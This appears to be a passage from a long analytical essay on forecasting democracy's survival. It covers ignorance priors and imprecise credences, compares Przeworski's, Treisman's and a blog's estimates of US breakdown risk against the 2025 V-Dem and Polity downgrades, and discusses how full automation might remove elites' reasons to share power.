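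A density proportional to 1/λ over all positive rates has an infinite total, so the forecaster must set lower and upper limits, and changing the lower limit alone moved the estimate between 39% and 79%. The forecaster could base the limits on the historical record, in which some democracies have lasted for two centuries and Fleck and Hanssen counted 65 modern breakdowns, but that would use the evidence that the ignorance prior was meant to replace.

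Norton questions whether the two observers are in the same position. If one measures a length of time in minutes and the other in seconds, both know that the number of minutes will be a sixtieth of the number of seconds. He accepts that Jaynes's assumption may be plausible, but thinks that only a perfect symmetry between the two descriptions would compel both observers to use the same prior.

Jeffreys also devised a more general rule, which makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the expected data would distinguish between neighbouring values. For a yearly hazard h observed over a fixed number of years, the prior is proportional to 1/√(h(1 − h)), which gives democracy a 5.6% chance of surviving a century. The rule is consistent under any change of variable, but the prior it gives depends on the data someone plans to collect. If they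 plan to watch until the democracy fails, the prior becomes proportional to 1/(h√(1 − h)), which again has an infinite total. It is odd for a person's ignorance of democracy's prospects to depend on when they plan to stop watching.

Jaynes's other method was to choose the probabilities with the highest entropy that still fit what is known. The entropy of a set of probabilities p is −Σ p ln p, which is larger when the probabilities are more evenly spread. Suppose a trusted survey gives democracy a 70% chance, and the other possibilities are dictatorship and rule by something else. Maximizing entropy gives those two 15% each. Without the survey, all three get 1/3, and if the list has only two items, each gets 1/2. The method takes in some kinds of evidence neatly, but the result still depends on which possibilities someone lists. Jaynes acknowledged a similar problem for continuous quantities,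 where the answer depends on a "measure" that is itself the prior for complete ignorance. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, argue that the method handles Bertrand's chords no better than indifference does and creates a new paradox.

### Looking for a natural partition

Some ways of dividing the possibilities may be better than others. Keynes tried to stop the principle of indifference from applying to alternatives that we can split or merge, as in the British Isles example. The statisticians Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman recommend using scientific judgement to choose a level of detail that is meaningful for the problem. A forecaster could therefore borrow political scientists' categories, but the people who drew these up wanted to measure regimes and had no reason to make them equally probable. Equal shares give democracy 1/2 under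 V-Dem, which has two types of autocracy and two of democracy, and 1/3 under Polity's conventional categories of autocracy, anocracy and democracy.

Norton finds it far-fetched that one description has a special property that justifies applying indifference to it alone. Even if one did, a sufficiently ignorant person would not know which description it was. To rule out the possibility altogether, he uses a puzzle in which two descriptions are exactly alike, adapted from Richard von Mises's question about a glass containing an unknown mixture of wine and water. In Norton's version, we know only that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2.

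We can replace the liquids with people. Suppose we know only that the ratio of people in democracies to people in autocracies will be between 1/2 and 2. If every value of this ratio is equally likely, the chance that most people will live in democracies is 2/3, because two thirds of the range lies above 1. If every value of the inverse ratio is equally likely instead, the chance that most people will live in autocracies is 2/3. The two ratios differ only in which group comes first, so nothing about them makes one more natural than the other.

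Jaynes admitted that he did not see how to apply his method to wine and water. He suspected that the puzzle leaves so many things unspecified that no probability distribution can reflect our ignorance of them all. Norton proves that this can happen for any quantity x about which we know only that it lies between 0 and 1, such as the share of people who will live in democracies. We can describe x equally well by 1 − x or by 1 − √(2x − x²). Each formula undoes itself when we apply it twice, so the old and new descriptions are symmetrical, and on Norton's principle a completely ignorant person should have the same prior for both. With 1 − x, this requires a 50% chance that the share is below one half, and with the square root, a 50% chance that it is below 29%. Both can hold only if there is no chance of a share between 29% and 50%, and other formulas rule out the rest of the range in the same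 way.

A defender of natural partitions could reasonably answer that 1 − x is the share of people outside democracies, while the square root has no meaningful interpretation. But that answer relies on knowledge of politics. Norton argues that equal probabilities are appropriate only if we know enough to pick the right partition, in which case we are not completely ignorant.

### Ignorance without a single probability

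Keynes believed that some probabilities have no numerical value. In 1937 he wrote that "we simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war or the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. Economists often use "risk" for cases where we can assign probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases where we can't. Weatherson (2005) argues in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* that uncertainty is our default state, and that being able to legitimately treat a proposition as merely risky is an achievement. He thinks indifference principles make that achievement trivial. By this standard, a forecaster who gives democracy a 50% chance of surviving because she lacks evidence is claiming to know more than she does.

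Norton defends the principle of indifference but denies that it yields a probability. He argues that a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in every proposition that is neither certain nor impossible. Suppose we are about to decode a message about democracy, and we discover that we have mixed up two codebooks, where every message in one means the opposite in the other. If we know nothing about democracy, this discovery should not change how strongly we believe any message. So we must believe each proposition exactly as much as its negation.

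This goes further than fifty-fifty, because the ignorant person must also have the same degree of belief in "the country will be a liberal democracy", in "the country will be an electoral democracy" and in "the country will be one or the other". If those degrees were probabilities of 50%, the last would have to equal the sum of the first two, or 100%. Norton avoids the contradiction by giving up numbers, but without them a forecaster cannot use Bayes's theorem, calculate an expected benefit or receive a log score.

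A less drastic option, defended by the philosopher James Joyce, is to represent a person's belief by a set of probabilities, known as imprecise credences. A forecaster might hold that democracy's chance of survival is anywhere from 10% to 90%, update every probability in the range on new evidence and see whether the range narrows. This distinguishes someone who knows that a coin is fair from someone who has no idea whether democracy will survive, even though both might answer 50% if asked for a single number. A forecaster with precise credences can record part of the difference by giving the coin's 50% more weight, but she still has to explain why the estimate for democracy starts at 50%.

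Laplace's rule shows how the range can shrink. Suppose the forecaster gives her prior the weight of two trials but lets her initial estimate be any number from 0 to 1. After s occurrences in n trials, her estimates run from s/(n + 2) to (s + 2)/(n + 2). One occurrence in 3 trials gives a range of 20% to 60%, and ten in 30 give 31% to 38%. If she also sets no limit on the prior's weight, the range stays at 0 to 1 however many trials she sees, because the set always includes priors with enough weight to outweigh them. So she must know, or decide, how much weight her prior should have against the evidence. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, thinks that imprecise credences largely agree with Norton's account of ignorance, but that Norton's condition about negation would need revising or dropping.

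Imprecise credences have a strange feature called dilation, in which learning something makes a credence less precise, whatever is learned. The philosopher Roger White used a coin example to argue that this is unacceptable. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 10% to 90% that some obscure Greek city was a democracy in 400 BC. A friend who knows the answer labels one side of a fair coin "democracy" and the other "not a democracy", putting the true label on heads. The forecaster tosses the coin and sees "democracy". The coin has therefore landed heads if the city was a democracy and tails if it was not, so her credence in heads, which was exactly 50%, must widen to a range of 10% to 90%. The other label would have had the same effect, so she knew before looking that her credence would become less precise.

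A forecaster who started at 50% for the city would have stayed at 50% for the coin, which is one of the better arguments for a precise ignorance prior. Joyce accepts the spread, on the grounds that once a forecaster knows the coin landed heads only if the city was democratic, she can't reasonably claim to know more about the coin than about the city. This seems right to many people when they consider her final state, but wrong when they consider that she could predict it in advance.

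A more practical objection to using a range of probabilities is that it can leave a government undecided. Suppose a programme to protect elections costs 40 units and will save 100 if democracy would otherwise fail. It is worth the money if the chance of failure is above 40%. A range of 10% to 90% doesn't settle the matter, but the government still has to choose whether to fund the programme. The programme is worth funding at a precise 50%, but not at the log-uniform prior's 31%. A precise prior settles the decision, but here the result depends on a choice of partition for which the government has no evidence.

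The philosopher Adam Elga argued that imprecise credences can also permit plainly foolish choices. Someone offers the forecaster a bet that pays her $15 if democracy survives and costs her $10 if it fails. A moment later she is offered the reverse bet, which pays $15 if democracy fails and costs $10 if it survives. If she takes both, she gains $5 whatever happens. But if her credence in survival is 10% to 90%, each bet has an expected loss at some credences in that range, so she may refuse both. Any precise credence would make at least one of them attractive. Defenders reply that if she knows both bets are coming, she should consider them together. That solves the puzzle about the bets, but it doesn't settle what the government should do.

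### Limiting the loss

The best defence of fifty-fifty does not depend on what it expresses. A forecaster who says 50% never loses more than 0.69 under the log score, while a 4-in-5 forecast has a penalty of 0.22 if it comes true and 1.61 if it doesn't. Let r be the proportion of such forecasts that come true. The 4-in-5 forecaster has the lower average penalty only if

0.223r + 1.609(1 − r) < 0.693.

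Rearranging gives 1.386r > 0.916, so r must be above about 66%. A forecaster who says 80% can therefore be somewhat overconfident and still do better than one who always says 50%, but if her forecasts come true only half the time, her average penalty rises to 0.92. Garfinkel's revised forecast of 65% is easier to justify, because it beats fifty-fifty if such forecasts come true more than about 58% of the time.

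Nobody knows how often forecasts about the next thousand years of politics come true, so a cautious person might prefer the forecast with the smallest worst-case penalty. For a question with two answers, that forecast is always 50%, because any other gives one answer less than 50% and has a penalty above 0.69 if that answer is right. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has defended the principle of indifference in a similar way, as the choice of someone extremely averse to inaccuracy.

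This defence addresses partition dependence by letting the question fix the partition. If the question is whether democracy will survive, there are two outcomes. If it is which of three kinds of government will prevail, the forecast that minimises the worst-case penalty is 1/3 for each, which gives a penalty of ln 3, or 1.10. A forecaster who faces both questions would have to give democracy 50% on one and 33% on the other. People who have to act on their forecasts usually face many overlapping questions at once.

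The limited penalty also doesn't make the forecast well calibrated, because the penalty is the same however often the events occur. If democracies survive such upheavals 80% of the time, a forecaster who always gives survival a 50% chance is underconfident. She could look well calibrated without knowing anything about democracy by tossing a coin before each question to decide whether to assign the 50% to survival or failure. About half of her forecasts would then come true, whatever the survival rate.

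Averaging gives some of the same protection without ignoring the argument for decline. A forecaster who cannot choose between 80% and 50% can give each equal weight and say 65%, which limits her penalty to 1.05. If she does this over a series of questions, using Bayes's theorem to shift the weights towards whichever approach has done better, her total penalty will never exceed that of the better approach by more than 0.69, however long the series. By contrast, a forecaster who always says 50% can fall behind a rival who knows the answers by up to 0.69 on every question.

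## Estimates of the risk that democracy breaks down in the United States

Before the 2020 presidential election, Donald Trump refused to promise that he would accept the result. The political scientist Adam Przeworski used the historical record to put the chance that the American electoral system would break down at 1 in 1.8 million per election. Daniel Treisman's *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) estimated a yearly risk between 1 in 5 million and 1 in 170, depending on the dataset. Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a blog post replying to Przeworski, put the yearly risk between 1 in 500 and 1 in 100. All three started from base rates, so they disagree about how much confidence a record with no comparable failures can justify.

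### A habit of handing over power

Przeworski's estimate depends on alternations, elections in which the governing party loses and hands over office. *"American Exceptionalism" and the 2020 Election* (Przeworski 2020) explains why they might protect a democracy. A losing party can accept defeat or resist, but resisting harms the party itself. If it expects a fair chance of winning next time, it does better to accept. The winner has a reason not to make defeat intolerable or permanent, because that would provoke resistance. Once both sides expect to take turns, neither gains by breaking the rules, and repetition turns the arrangement into a habit. The United States had gone through 22 alternations since 1800, more than any other country.

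*The US 2020 Election and Learning from History* (Przeworski 2021) divides each country's history from 1820 to 2008 into spells, periods in which elections followed the rules without interruption. Of 423 spells, 214 broke down before the first alternation in power. Of the 156 that reached one alternation, 26 broke down before the second, and of the 23 that reached six, one broke down before the seventh. None of the 18 spells with more than six alternations had broken down by 2008.

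Eighteen unbroken spells cannot by themselves justify odds of millions to one. If we apply the rule of succession to them, the chance that another such spell would eventually break is 1 in 20. Przeworski's 2021 paper gets a much smaller number from a probit regression, which combines a country's characteristics into a score and uses the tail of a bell curve to convert the score into a probability. A score of 0 means 50%, −2 means about 2%, −3 means about 0.1% and −6 means 1 in a billion. Nearly all the breakdowns happened in countries with few alternations, so those countries largely determine how fast the score falls as alternations accumulate. The model extends the same pattern to 22 alternations, where there is no other country to check it against.

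That far into the tail, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. A logit regression, the usual alternative, fits the middle of most datasets about as well as a probit, with coefficients roughly 1.7 times as large. A probit score of −6 would become a logit score of about −10.2, or a chance of about 1 in 27,000 instead of 1 in a billion.

Przeworski's own estimates have varied by a factor of about 600. Before the 2020 vote, he put the risk at 1 in 1.8 million elections. He raised it to 1 in 1.6 million two weeks after the vote, then lowered it to about 1 in a billion in 2021. In a diary of the second Trump presidency, Przeworski (2025) returned to 1 in 1.8 million, but per year rather than per election. Since presidential elections take place every four years, that is about four times the risk he stated in 2020.

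### Treisman's survival models

Treisman estimated the hazard of democratic breakdown for every democracy with usable data, using Weibull survival models, in which the hazard can rise or fall steadily as a democracy ages. He fitted a separate model to each of several measures of democracy, including those from Polity, V-Dem and Freedom House, and the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, which records when countries first met electoral standards such as holding competitive elections.

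The main models include each country's income per head, economic growth, years of past democracy, number of past breakdowns and previous year's democracy score. They also include whether it has a presidential system, how democratic its neighbours are, whether the Cold War had ended, and whether democracies or autocracies had been growing faster. Democracies with higher incomes, faster growth and more democratic experience were generally less likely to break down. In the Polity model, doubling income per head cuts the hazard of breakdown by about 35%, and each additional percentage point of growth cuts it by 8%.

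For the United States, using the latest years available to him, Treisman obtained these results. We calculated the last column from his coefficients.

| Measure | What counts as failure | Yearly hazard for the US | Effect of doubling a country's years of democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House | Losing the "Free" label | 0.006 (1 in 170) | Hazard falls by 27% |
| V-Dem | Becoming an autocracy | 0.0007 (1 in 1,400) | Hazard falls by 80% |
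| Polity | Falling below +6 | 0.0004 (1 in 2,500) | Hazard falls by 83% |
| Lexical Index | Losing electoral democracy | 0.0000002 (1 in 5 million) | Hazard falls by a factor of more than a billion |

The highest hazard is 30,000 times the lowest. The Freedom House figure is 15 times the Polity figure, partly because a country can lose the Free label when civil liberties shrink, even if its elections remain competitive. The Freedom House data also begin only in 1972, and in that model a long democratic history lowers the estimated hazard much less.

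The Polity figure is in turn 2,000 times the Lexical Index figure, most likely because of the extreme coefficient on democratic experience. The United States had been a democracy for 219 years by the Lexical Index's definition, so its estimated hazard is unusually sensitive to this coefficient, whose 95% confidence interval spans more than nine orders of magnitude. Treisman's models also let the hazard change with the age of the current democracy, which may cancel much of the effect of democratic experience.

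Treisman asks readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously and is more interested in comparisons. He finds that Germany in 1932 was 115 times as likely to stop being a democracy as the United States was in 2018, and Chile in 1972 was 234 times as likely. The American economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year to raise the country's hazard to Chile's level. When Treisman removed the variables that had no significant effect, the American hazard rose only from 0.0004 to 0.0005, but the ratio of Germany's hazard to the American one fell from 115 to 62.

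These comparisons are more believable than a hazard of 1 in 5 million, but they also depend on extrapolation. According to Treisman, no democracy has failed with an income above about $26,000 per head or after more than 52 years, leaving aside foreign occupation. In an earlier article for Good Authority, he put the limits at $22,000 and 65 years. Hungary then exceeded the income limit when V-Dem and Freedom House both downgraded it in 2018. The United States was still more than twice as rich as Hungary, so the exception is little evidence about American democracy, but it shows that a limit drawn from past cases can soon be broken.

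Newer income figures support Treisman's optimism. *Democratic Resilience in the United States* compares the incomes of backsliding countries with a threshold from Przeworski's earlier work, about $36,000 per head in 2025 prices. Of these countries, only the United States, at nearly $90,000, and South Korea, at under $38,000, were above the threshold, and South Korea had so far fended off the major threats to its democracy.

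Treisman's models leave out political polarization because he could find no reliable measure of it. V-Dem's measure rated the United States in 2020 as more polarized than Rwanda in 1994 or Spain in 1935. He also examined weakening public support for democracy and politicians' abandonment of norms of restraint, two other common reasons for pessimism. Falling public support came before democratic decline in weaker democracies, but he found no such relationship in liberal ones. A study of Latin America had linked democratic breakdown to politicians' attitudes, but that result disappeared when he removed Argentina and Uruguay, where armies with radical views had wanted dictatorship. Treisman is right that the evidence for these dangers is thin, but there is also little evidence that they add nothing to the risk, which a model effectively assumes when it omits them.

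The published version of the paper, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023), still calls the American risk "extremely low". Its wider conclusion is slightly more cautious than the draft's, calling alarm about a global slide into autocracy "premature" rather than "exaggerated".

### Predicting the breakdowns of 2000 to 2018

Treisman tested his approach by fitting simpler models, which included only income and state capacity, to data up to 1999. He then used them to predict how many democracies would fail from 2000 to 2018. These predictions used each country's actual income and state capacity in those years rather than forecasts.

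| Measure | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Ranking accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | 22 | 22 | 0.76 |
| Freedom House | 24 | 22 | 0.82 |
| Lexical Index | 30 | 31 | 0.82 |
| V-Dem | 19 | 40 | 0.78 |

The last column is the probability that a model gave a higher hazard to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen survival. Random guessing would score 0.5.

The first three totals are very close, but V-Dem recorded more than twice as many failures as the model predicted. If breakdowns were independent, chance would rarely move the total more than about nine from the predicted 19. Treisman raised the V-Dem prediction to 46 by adding growth, past breakdowns and other measures of fragility. However, he added these after seeing the shortfall, and the same additions made the Polity and Lexical Index models predict too many failures.

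Even a perfect prediction of the total number of breakdowns would be weak evidence about the American risk, because poor and young democracies account for most of the predicted failures. If the true American hazard were 1% a year, 25 times the models' estimate of 0.04%, the expected total over those 19 years would rise by less than 0.2.

Treisman also compared his method with machine-learning forecasts that Morgan and colleagues published in 2019, which used about 450 variables to predict which countries V-Dem would downgrade in 2019 and 2020. Seven electoral democracies became autocracies in those years. Morgan and colleagues had listed three of them among the 20 most at risk, and Treisman's simpler models identified four. Four liberal democracies lost that status. Three were on the equivalent list from Morgan and colleagues, and Treisman's models identified all four.

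This is a good result for a small model, but the difference is one extra country in each group. There were roughly 40 liberal democracies at the time, so a random list of 20 would have included two of the four on average. Treisman also knew the outcomes when he ran his test, although he fitted the models only to earlier data.

### What 1,076 years without a breakdown can show

Skeptonomics doubted that anyone could measure a risk of 1 in 1.8 million with data on about a hundred democracies. The post uses a dataset by Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland in which about a quarter of new democracies became dictatorships within ten years, but none did after reaching age fifty. The 25 democracies that reached that age had survived a combined 1,076 years beyond it.

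The raw frequency of breakdown in those years is zero. The rule of succession instead gives 1/(1,076 + 2), or about 0.1% a year. To find the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, we look for the hazard h at which a record this clean would have only a 2.5% chance of occurring:

(1 − h)^1,076 = 0.025.

This gives h = 0.34%, about 6,000 times the yearly risk in Przeworski's diary. The record is therefore compatible with both figures, and only the assumptions built into his regression favour the lower one.

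Even 0.34% is too low if the years are not independent. One president usually governs for at least four years, and a recession or a war can threaten many democracies at once. Statisticians deal with this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would contain the same amount of information. For N observations in groups of m, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, a standard formula is

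N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The 25 older democracies have lasted an average of 43 years past the age of fifty. If ρ is 0, all 1,076 of those years count as independent. If ρ is 0.1, they count as about 207 independent years, and the rule of succession gives a risk of 0.5%. If ρ is 1, they count as only 25, and the risk is 1/27, or 3.7%. Skeptonomics considers both extremes unrealistic and settles on a risk of 0.2% to 1%, which corresponds to a ρ between about 0.03 and 0.24 in this formula. The range is a judgement, since a record with no breakdowns cannot show how breakdowns cluster.

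The 3.7% figure is a yearly risk only if a country's 43 years of survival count as no more evidence than a single year. If we instead treat each country's whole record as one trial, 3.7% is the chance of failing at some point in about 43 years, or about 0.09% a year. The 25 countries are therefore a good reason to distrust very low estimates of the yearly risk, but they are weak evidence that old democracies fail about once every 27 years.

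Skeptonomics also cites the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng, who showed in 2001 that standard logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events because its coefficients are biased when the data contain few events. Forecasters often make this worse by ignoring the uncertainty in the final score. For example, a score of −6 in a probit model implies a probability of about 1 in a billion. But if the score has a standard error of 1, the average probability across the plausible scores is about 1 in 90,000, because scores closer to zero imply much higher probabilities. With a standard error of 2, the average is about 1 in 270.

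All of these estimates are for an ordinary year in an old democracy, which 2020 was not. Suppose a president who won't commit to accepting defeat is ten times as likely to appear in a year that ends in breakdown as in one that does not. A prior of 0.5% then rises to about 5%, roughly what Skeptonomics finds plausible for 2020. A prior of 1 in 1.8 million rises only to 1 in 180,000. Raising that prior to 5% would take evidence almost 100,000 times as likely in a year of breakdown, and hardly any political news is that informative.

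### From the 2020 election to the downgrades of 2025

Two weeks after the 2020 election, Przeworski expected Trump to declare victory, become a candidate for 2024 and leave office peacefully. He was wrong about the peaceful departure. Trump never conceded, a crowd invaded Congress on the day it was due to ratify the result, and Joe Biden took office surrounded by troops.

Democracy had not broken down, so these events did not contradict Przeworski's forecast. He nevertheless called them an anomaly, because he could find nothing similar in any rich democracy with a long history of peaceful alternation. In LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014), he had warned that an outside event could end even a long run of peaceful elections. In 2021 he suggested polarization as the missing factor. If the parties hate each other enough, losing an election may come to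 seem worse than violent conflict, and the habit of taking turns in office no longer prevents it. He offered this as speculation and did not revise the model.

In *Were Political Scientists Too Pessimistic About American Democracy?*, Pepinsky (2020) argued that nobody could yet know whether the pessimists had been wrong, because there is no good way to measure how strong American institutions are. Probability theory supports his conclusion, since surviving one election hardly helps to choose between risk estimates of 1% and 1 in 1.8 million. The chance of an election without a breakdown is 99% under the first estimate and almost 100% under the second.

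On V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and its world rank dropped from 20th to 51st in 2025 alone. Nord and colleagues describe the 2025 fall as the country's largest in any year since 1789. Their rating of how far Congress constrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest in more than a century, while the rating for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. With these declines, the United States lost the classification as a liberal democracy that it had held for over fifty years.

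The electoral ratings stayed stable, but V-Dem updates the election-specific ones only in election years. Those scores for 2025 therefore reflect the November 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues considered free and fair, and cannot show whether elections have become less free or fair since. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) points out that the next test will be the congressional elections of November 2026.

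The Center for Systemic Peace, which runs Polity, has rated the United States much more harshly. It lowered the American score from +10 to +8 in 2016, to +7 in 2019 and to +5 in 2020, just below Polity's threshold for democracy, before raising it to +8 in 2021. It then set the score at 0 from 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office. It rated the United States as having "unlimited executive authority" and described a "presidential coup". Victor explains in *The US Is No Longer a Democracy. Will It Stay That Way?* that the decision drew on the criminal cases against Trump and on the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling that gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution.

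The events therefore test each forecast differently:

| Forecast | Threshold | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Przeworski, 1 in 1.8 million | Elections stop following constitutional rules | Not crossed |
| Treisman, 0.0007 a year | V-Dem reclassifies the country as an autocracy | Not crossed |
| Treisman, 0.0004 a year | Polity score falls below +6 | Crossed in 2020 and again in 2025, according to Polity |
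| Treisman, plotted on a graph without a stated figure | V-Dem stops classifying the country as a liberal democracy | Crossed in 2025 |

Przeworski's forecast of 1 in 1.8 million did not cover the loss of liberal status, so that loss does not refute it. Losing liberal status is also not especially rare. Chile, Slovenia, Portugal and the Czech Republic all lost it in 2019 and 2020, a rate of about 5% of liberal democracies a year. The United States is richer than any of them, so a forecaster might have started with a somewhat lower probability, but nothing in that record suggests odds of thousands to one against.

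The decline makes a later breakdown more likely. Treisman's V-Dem model includes the previous year's score for electoral democracy, and a fall of 0.1 in that score multiplies the hazard by about 3.6. If the American score fell that far and nothing else changed, a hazard of 0.0007 would rise to about 0.0025, or 1 in 400.

### Disagreement about the ratings

Treisman thinks Polity was wrong to downgrade the United States in 2020. The new rating equaled those of Mali and Niger in 2018, and it implied that an American president faced weaker constraints than Robert Mugabe had in Zimbabwe. Polity justified the downgrade partly by citing a purge of disloyal officials. But Treisman points out that Polity had kept the American score for executive constraints at its maximum during the anti-communist purges of 1947 to 1956, when about 2,700 federal workers lost their jobs and 12,000 resigned. It had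 also given the country the top overall score of +10 throughout the era of racial segregation in the South. He adds that the courts and state officials successfully resisted Trump's attempts to overturn the 2020 result.

Those are strong objections to the 2020 rating, but they do not settle whether the 2025 one is right. Treisman's use of Polity is still somewhat awkward. He relies on its ratings to estimate the hazard, but when Polity recorded the event that his model implied was extremely unlikely, he excluded it from his list of failures. He concedes that a very rare event might have happened.

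With a very low prior, a forecaster should doubt even a rating that shows a breakdown. Suppose Polity downgrades a democracy whenever it really breaks down, but also wrongly downgrades an established democracy in 1% of years. A forecaster who starts with a hazard of 0.04% and sees a downgrade should give only a 4% chance that democracy really broke down. One who starts at 1%, and agrees about Polity's reliability, should give about 50%.

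The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have criticized expert ratings more generally. They found little sign of a global decline in democracy in more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections. Ratings may have fallen because experts have become gloomier and now give lower scores for the same behaviour. Treisman also told an audience in November 2023 that Freedom House and V-Dem had downgraded inconsistent sets of countries, according to Stanford's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*. Pew Research Center notes that other scholars have responded to criticism of the ratings. In August 2020, Little argued that major backsliding in the United States would almost certainly not happen, because it had happened only in far poorer and younger democracies.

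Election results are a reasonable check on whether a country is still a democracy. American governing parties lost the presidency in 2020 and 2024, and both times the winner took office. But election results would reveal little about whether Congress still investigates the president, the area where V-Dem recorded the steepest decline. The case against expert coding is therefore a stronger reply to Polity's claim that American democracy has ended than to V-Dem's claim that it has become less liberal.

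Przeworski also defines democracy by elections, as a system in which voters can choose and remove governments. He defended this definition in an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, *Professor Przeworski*, and denied that there was a worldwide crisis of democracy. By that definition, the United States was still a democracy in 2025. Yet when he repeated his 1-in-1.8-million estimate in the diary that February, he no longer seemed willing to rely on it, adding that neither his statistics nor his theories equipped him to understand what was happening.

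Treisman's position in the 2023 talk was easier to reconcile with what followed. He still considered a breakdown of American democracy extremely unlikely but called an erosion in its quality "quite plausible".

### What extreme confidence costs

If democracy broke down, the log score penalty for Przeworski's forecast of 1 in 1.8 million would be ln(1,800,000), or 14.4, compared with 0.69 for a fifty-fifty forecast. But the fifty-fifty forecast also has a penalty of 0.69 in years without a breakdown, when the penalty for Przeworski's is almost zero. His forecast therefore has the lower average penalty unless breakdowns occur in more than about 4.8% of years.

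A better comparison is with the 0.1% forecast from the rule of succession, which has a penalty of about 7.0 if democracy breaks down and 0.0009 if it does not. A forecaster who says 1 in 1.8 million instead reduces the penalty by 0.0009 in each year without a breakdown, but increases it by 7.4 in a year with one. It would take about 8,000 years without a breakdown to offset one such increase. Nobody has 8,000 years of data on old democracies, so the additional confidence can reduce the total penalty only slightly but could increase it a great deal.

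Small differences between yearly hazards also become large ones when we compound them:

| Estimate | Yearly hazard | At least one breakdown in 50 years | At least one breakdown in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treisman, Lexical Index | 0.00002% | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| Przeworski, 2025 wording | 0.00006% | 0.003% | 0.06% |
| Treisman, Polity | 0.04% | 2% | 33% |
| Treisman, V-Dem | 0.07% | 3% | 50% |
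| Skeptonomics, lower figure | 0.2% | 10% | 86% |
| Treisman, Freedom House | 0.6% | 26% | 99.8% |
| Skeptonomics, higher figure | 1% | 39% | More than 99.9% |

Most of these estimates imply that American democracy is more likely than not to survive fifty years without interruption, and a forecaster who started at 50% would need a good reason to ignore them. Over a thousand years, the estimates range from near-certain survival to near-certain failure. Treisman's V-Dem hazard, which he calls extremely low, implies a 50% chance of survival over that period. The thousand-year figures assume that the hazard stays constant, but in Treisman's models it depends on growth, neighbouring countries and, above all, a long history of being rich and democratic. A forecast for a thousand years, or for fifty years of rapid automation, therefore requires a view about whether wealth and democratic experience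 will continue to protect democracies.

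## Whether the historical record still applies once machines do the work

Treisman warns that his forecasts hold only if the mechanisms behind past patterns persist. Garfinkel suspected they would not, based on an economic theory of why democracy spread in the nineteenth century. According to this theory, elites shared power because they needed ordinary people's work and feared their anger. Machines that could do all human work, including police work, might remove both reasons.

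### Why industrial elites gave up power

Rich elites had a reason to deny poor people the vote, since poor voters could use it to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended it mainly because of the threat of revolution. An elite facing riots could have offered money and kept power, but the rioters had reason to expect the payments to stop once they went home. Giving them the vote made the promise of redistribution believable, because they could then set the taxes themselves.

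Suppose a poor person earns 1 unit a year. The highest taxes the rich can't dodge would raise this to 1.6. A revolution would raise it to only 1.5, because the poor would seize everything but destroy much of it. If the poor can threaten a revolution in only one year in ten, an elite that keeps power will pay these taxes only in those years. The poor will then average about 1.06 in the long run, so they do better to revolt while they can. If they have the vote, they can get 1.6 every year and no longer want a revolution, and the elite would rather pay the taxes than lose everything. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later posted a correction under the same title, so the paper's exact results deserve less weight than this logic.

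British history fits the theory fairly well. Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in 1831 after two decades of unrest, and told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." His reform brought the electorate to 813,000 and left some 23 million people without a vote. Parliament saw little need to go further until an economic slump and the Hyde Park riots of 1866. The following year it raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. As the theory predicts, taxes more than doubled as a share of national product between 1867 and 1927, although the First World War must account for part of the rise.

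Acemoglu and Robinson also consider three rival explanations: that elites came to believe in wider suffrage, that elite factions competed for new supporters, and that the middle class drove reform. They accept that all three probably contributed, especially to votes for women, and describe the American evidence as more mixed. If beliefs mattered more than Acemoglu and Robinson think, democracy depends less on the value of labour.

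Garfinkel used their wider work to explain why industrialization made elites less resistant to democracy. Landowners had a lot to fear from poor voters, who could divide a large estate among themselves without much loss of output. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also gained from public schools because they needed educated workers. Repression became riskier too, because workers crowded into cities where they could organize, armies relied on mass conscription, and disruption in one place could damage a long supply chain.

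The theory applies to whether democracy survives as well as to how people first get the vote. In their later book, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that democracy consolidates when elites have no strong incentive to overthrow it.

### What full automation would remove

Garfinkel expected human labour to lose nearly all its value once machines became cheaper and better at everything. Strikes and draft resistance would then put no pressure on anyone. If machines could also suppress protests, elites would have little to fear from a revolt. In the example above, automated police might reduce the poor's expected payoff in a revolution from 1.5 to less than 1. The poor would then have nothing to gain by rebelling, and the rich would not have to offer them votes or money.

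He also thought elites would have more to lose from democracy. Most people might live on welfare payments while a few lived on investments, and voters could redistribute the investment income without discouraging anyone from working. Elites would also no longer benefit from paying for schools. His argument therefore implies that more existing democracies would break down and fewer new ones would form.

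*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel 2026), a paper for a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, reaches a similar conclusion but gives less weight to the fear of revolt and emphasizes armies and education. Most European countries adopted universal suffrage around the time of major wars, when rulers needed willing soldiers and taxpayers. Von Knebel doubts that elites mainly feared revolt, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are no more likely to be democracies. This is weak evidence, since rioters and strikers can threaten a government without owning guns. The paper also concentrates on transitions that rulers started or assisted, which makes revolt look less important than it may have been.

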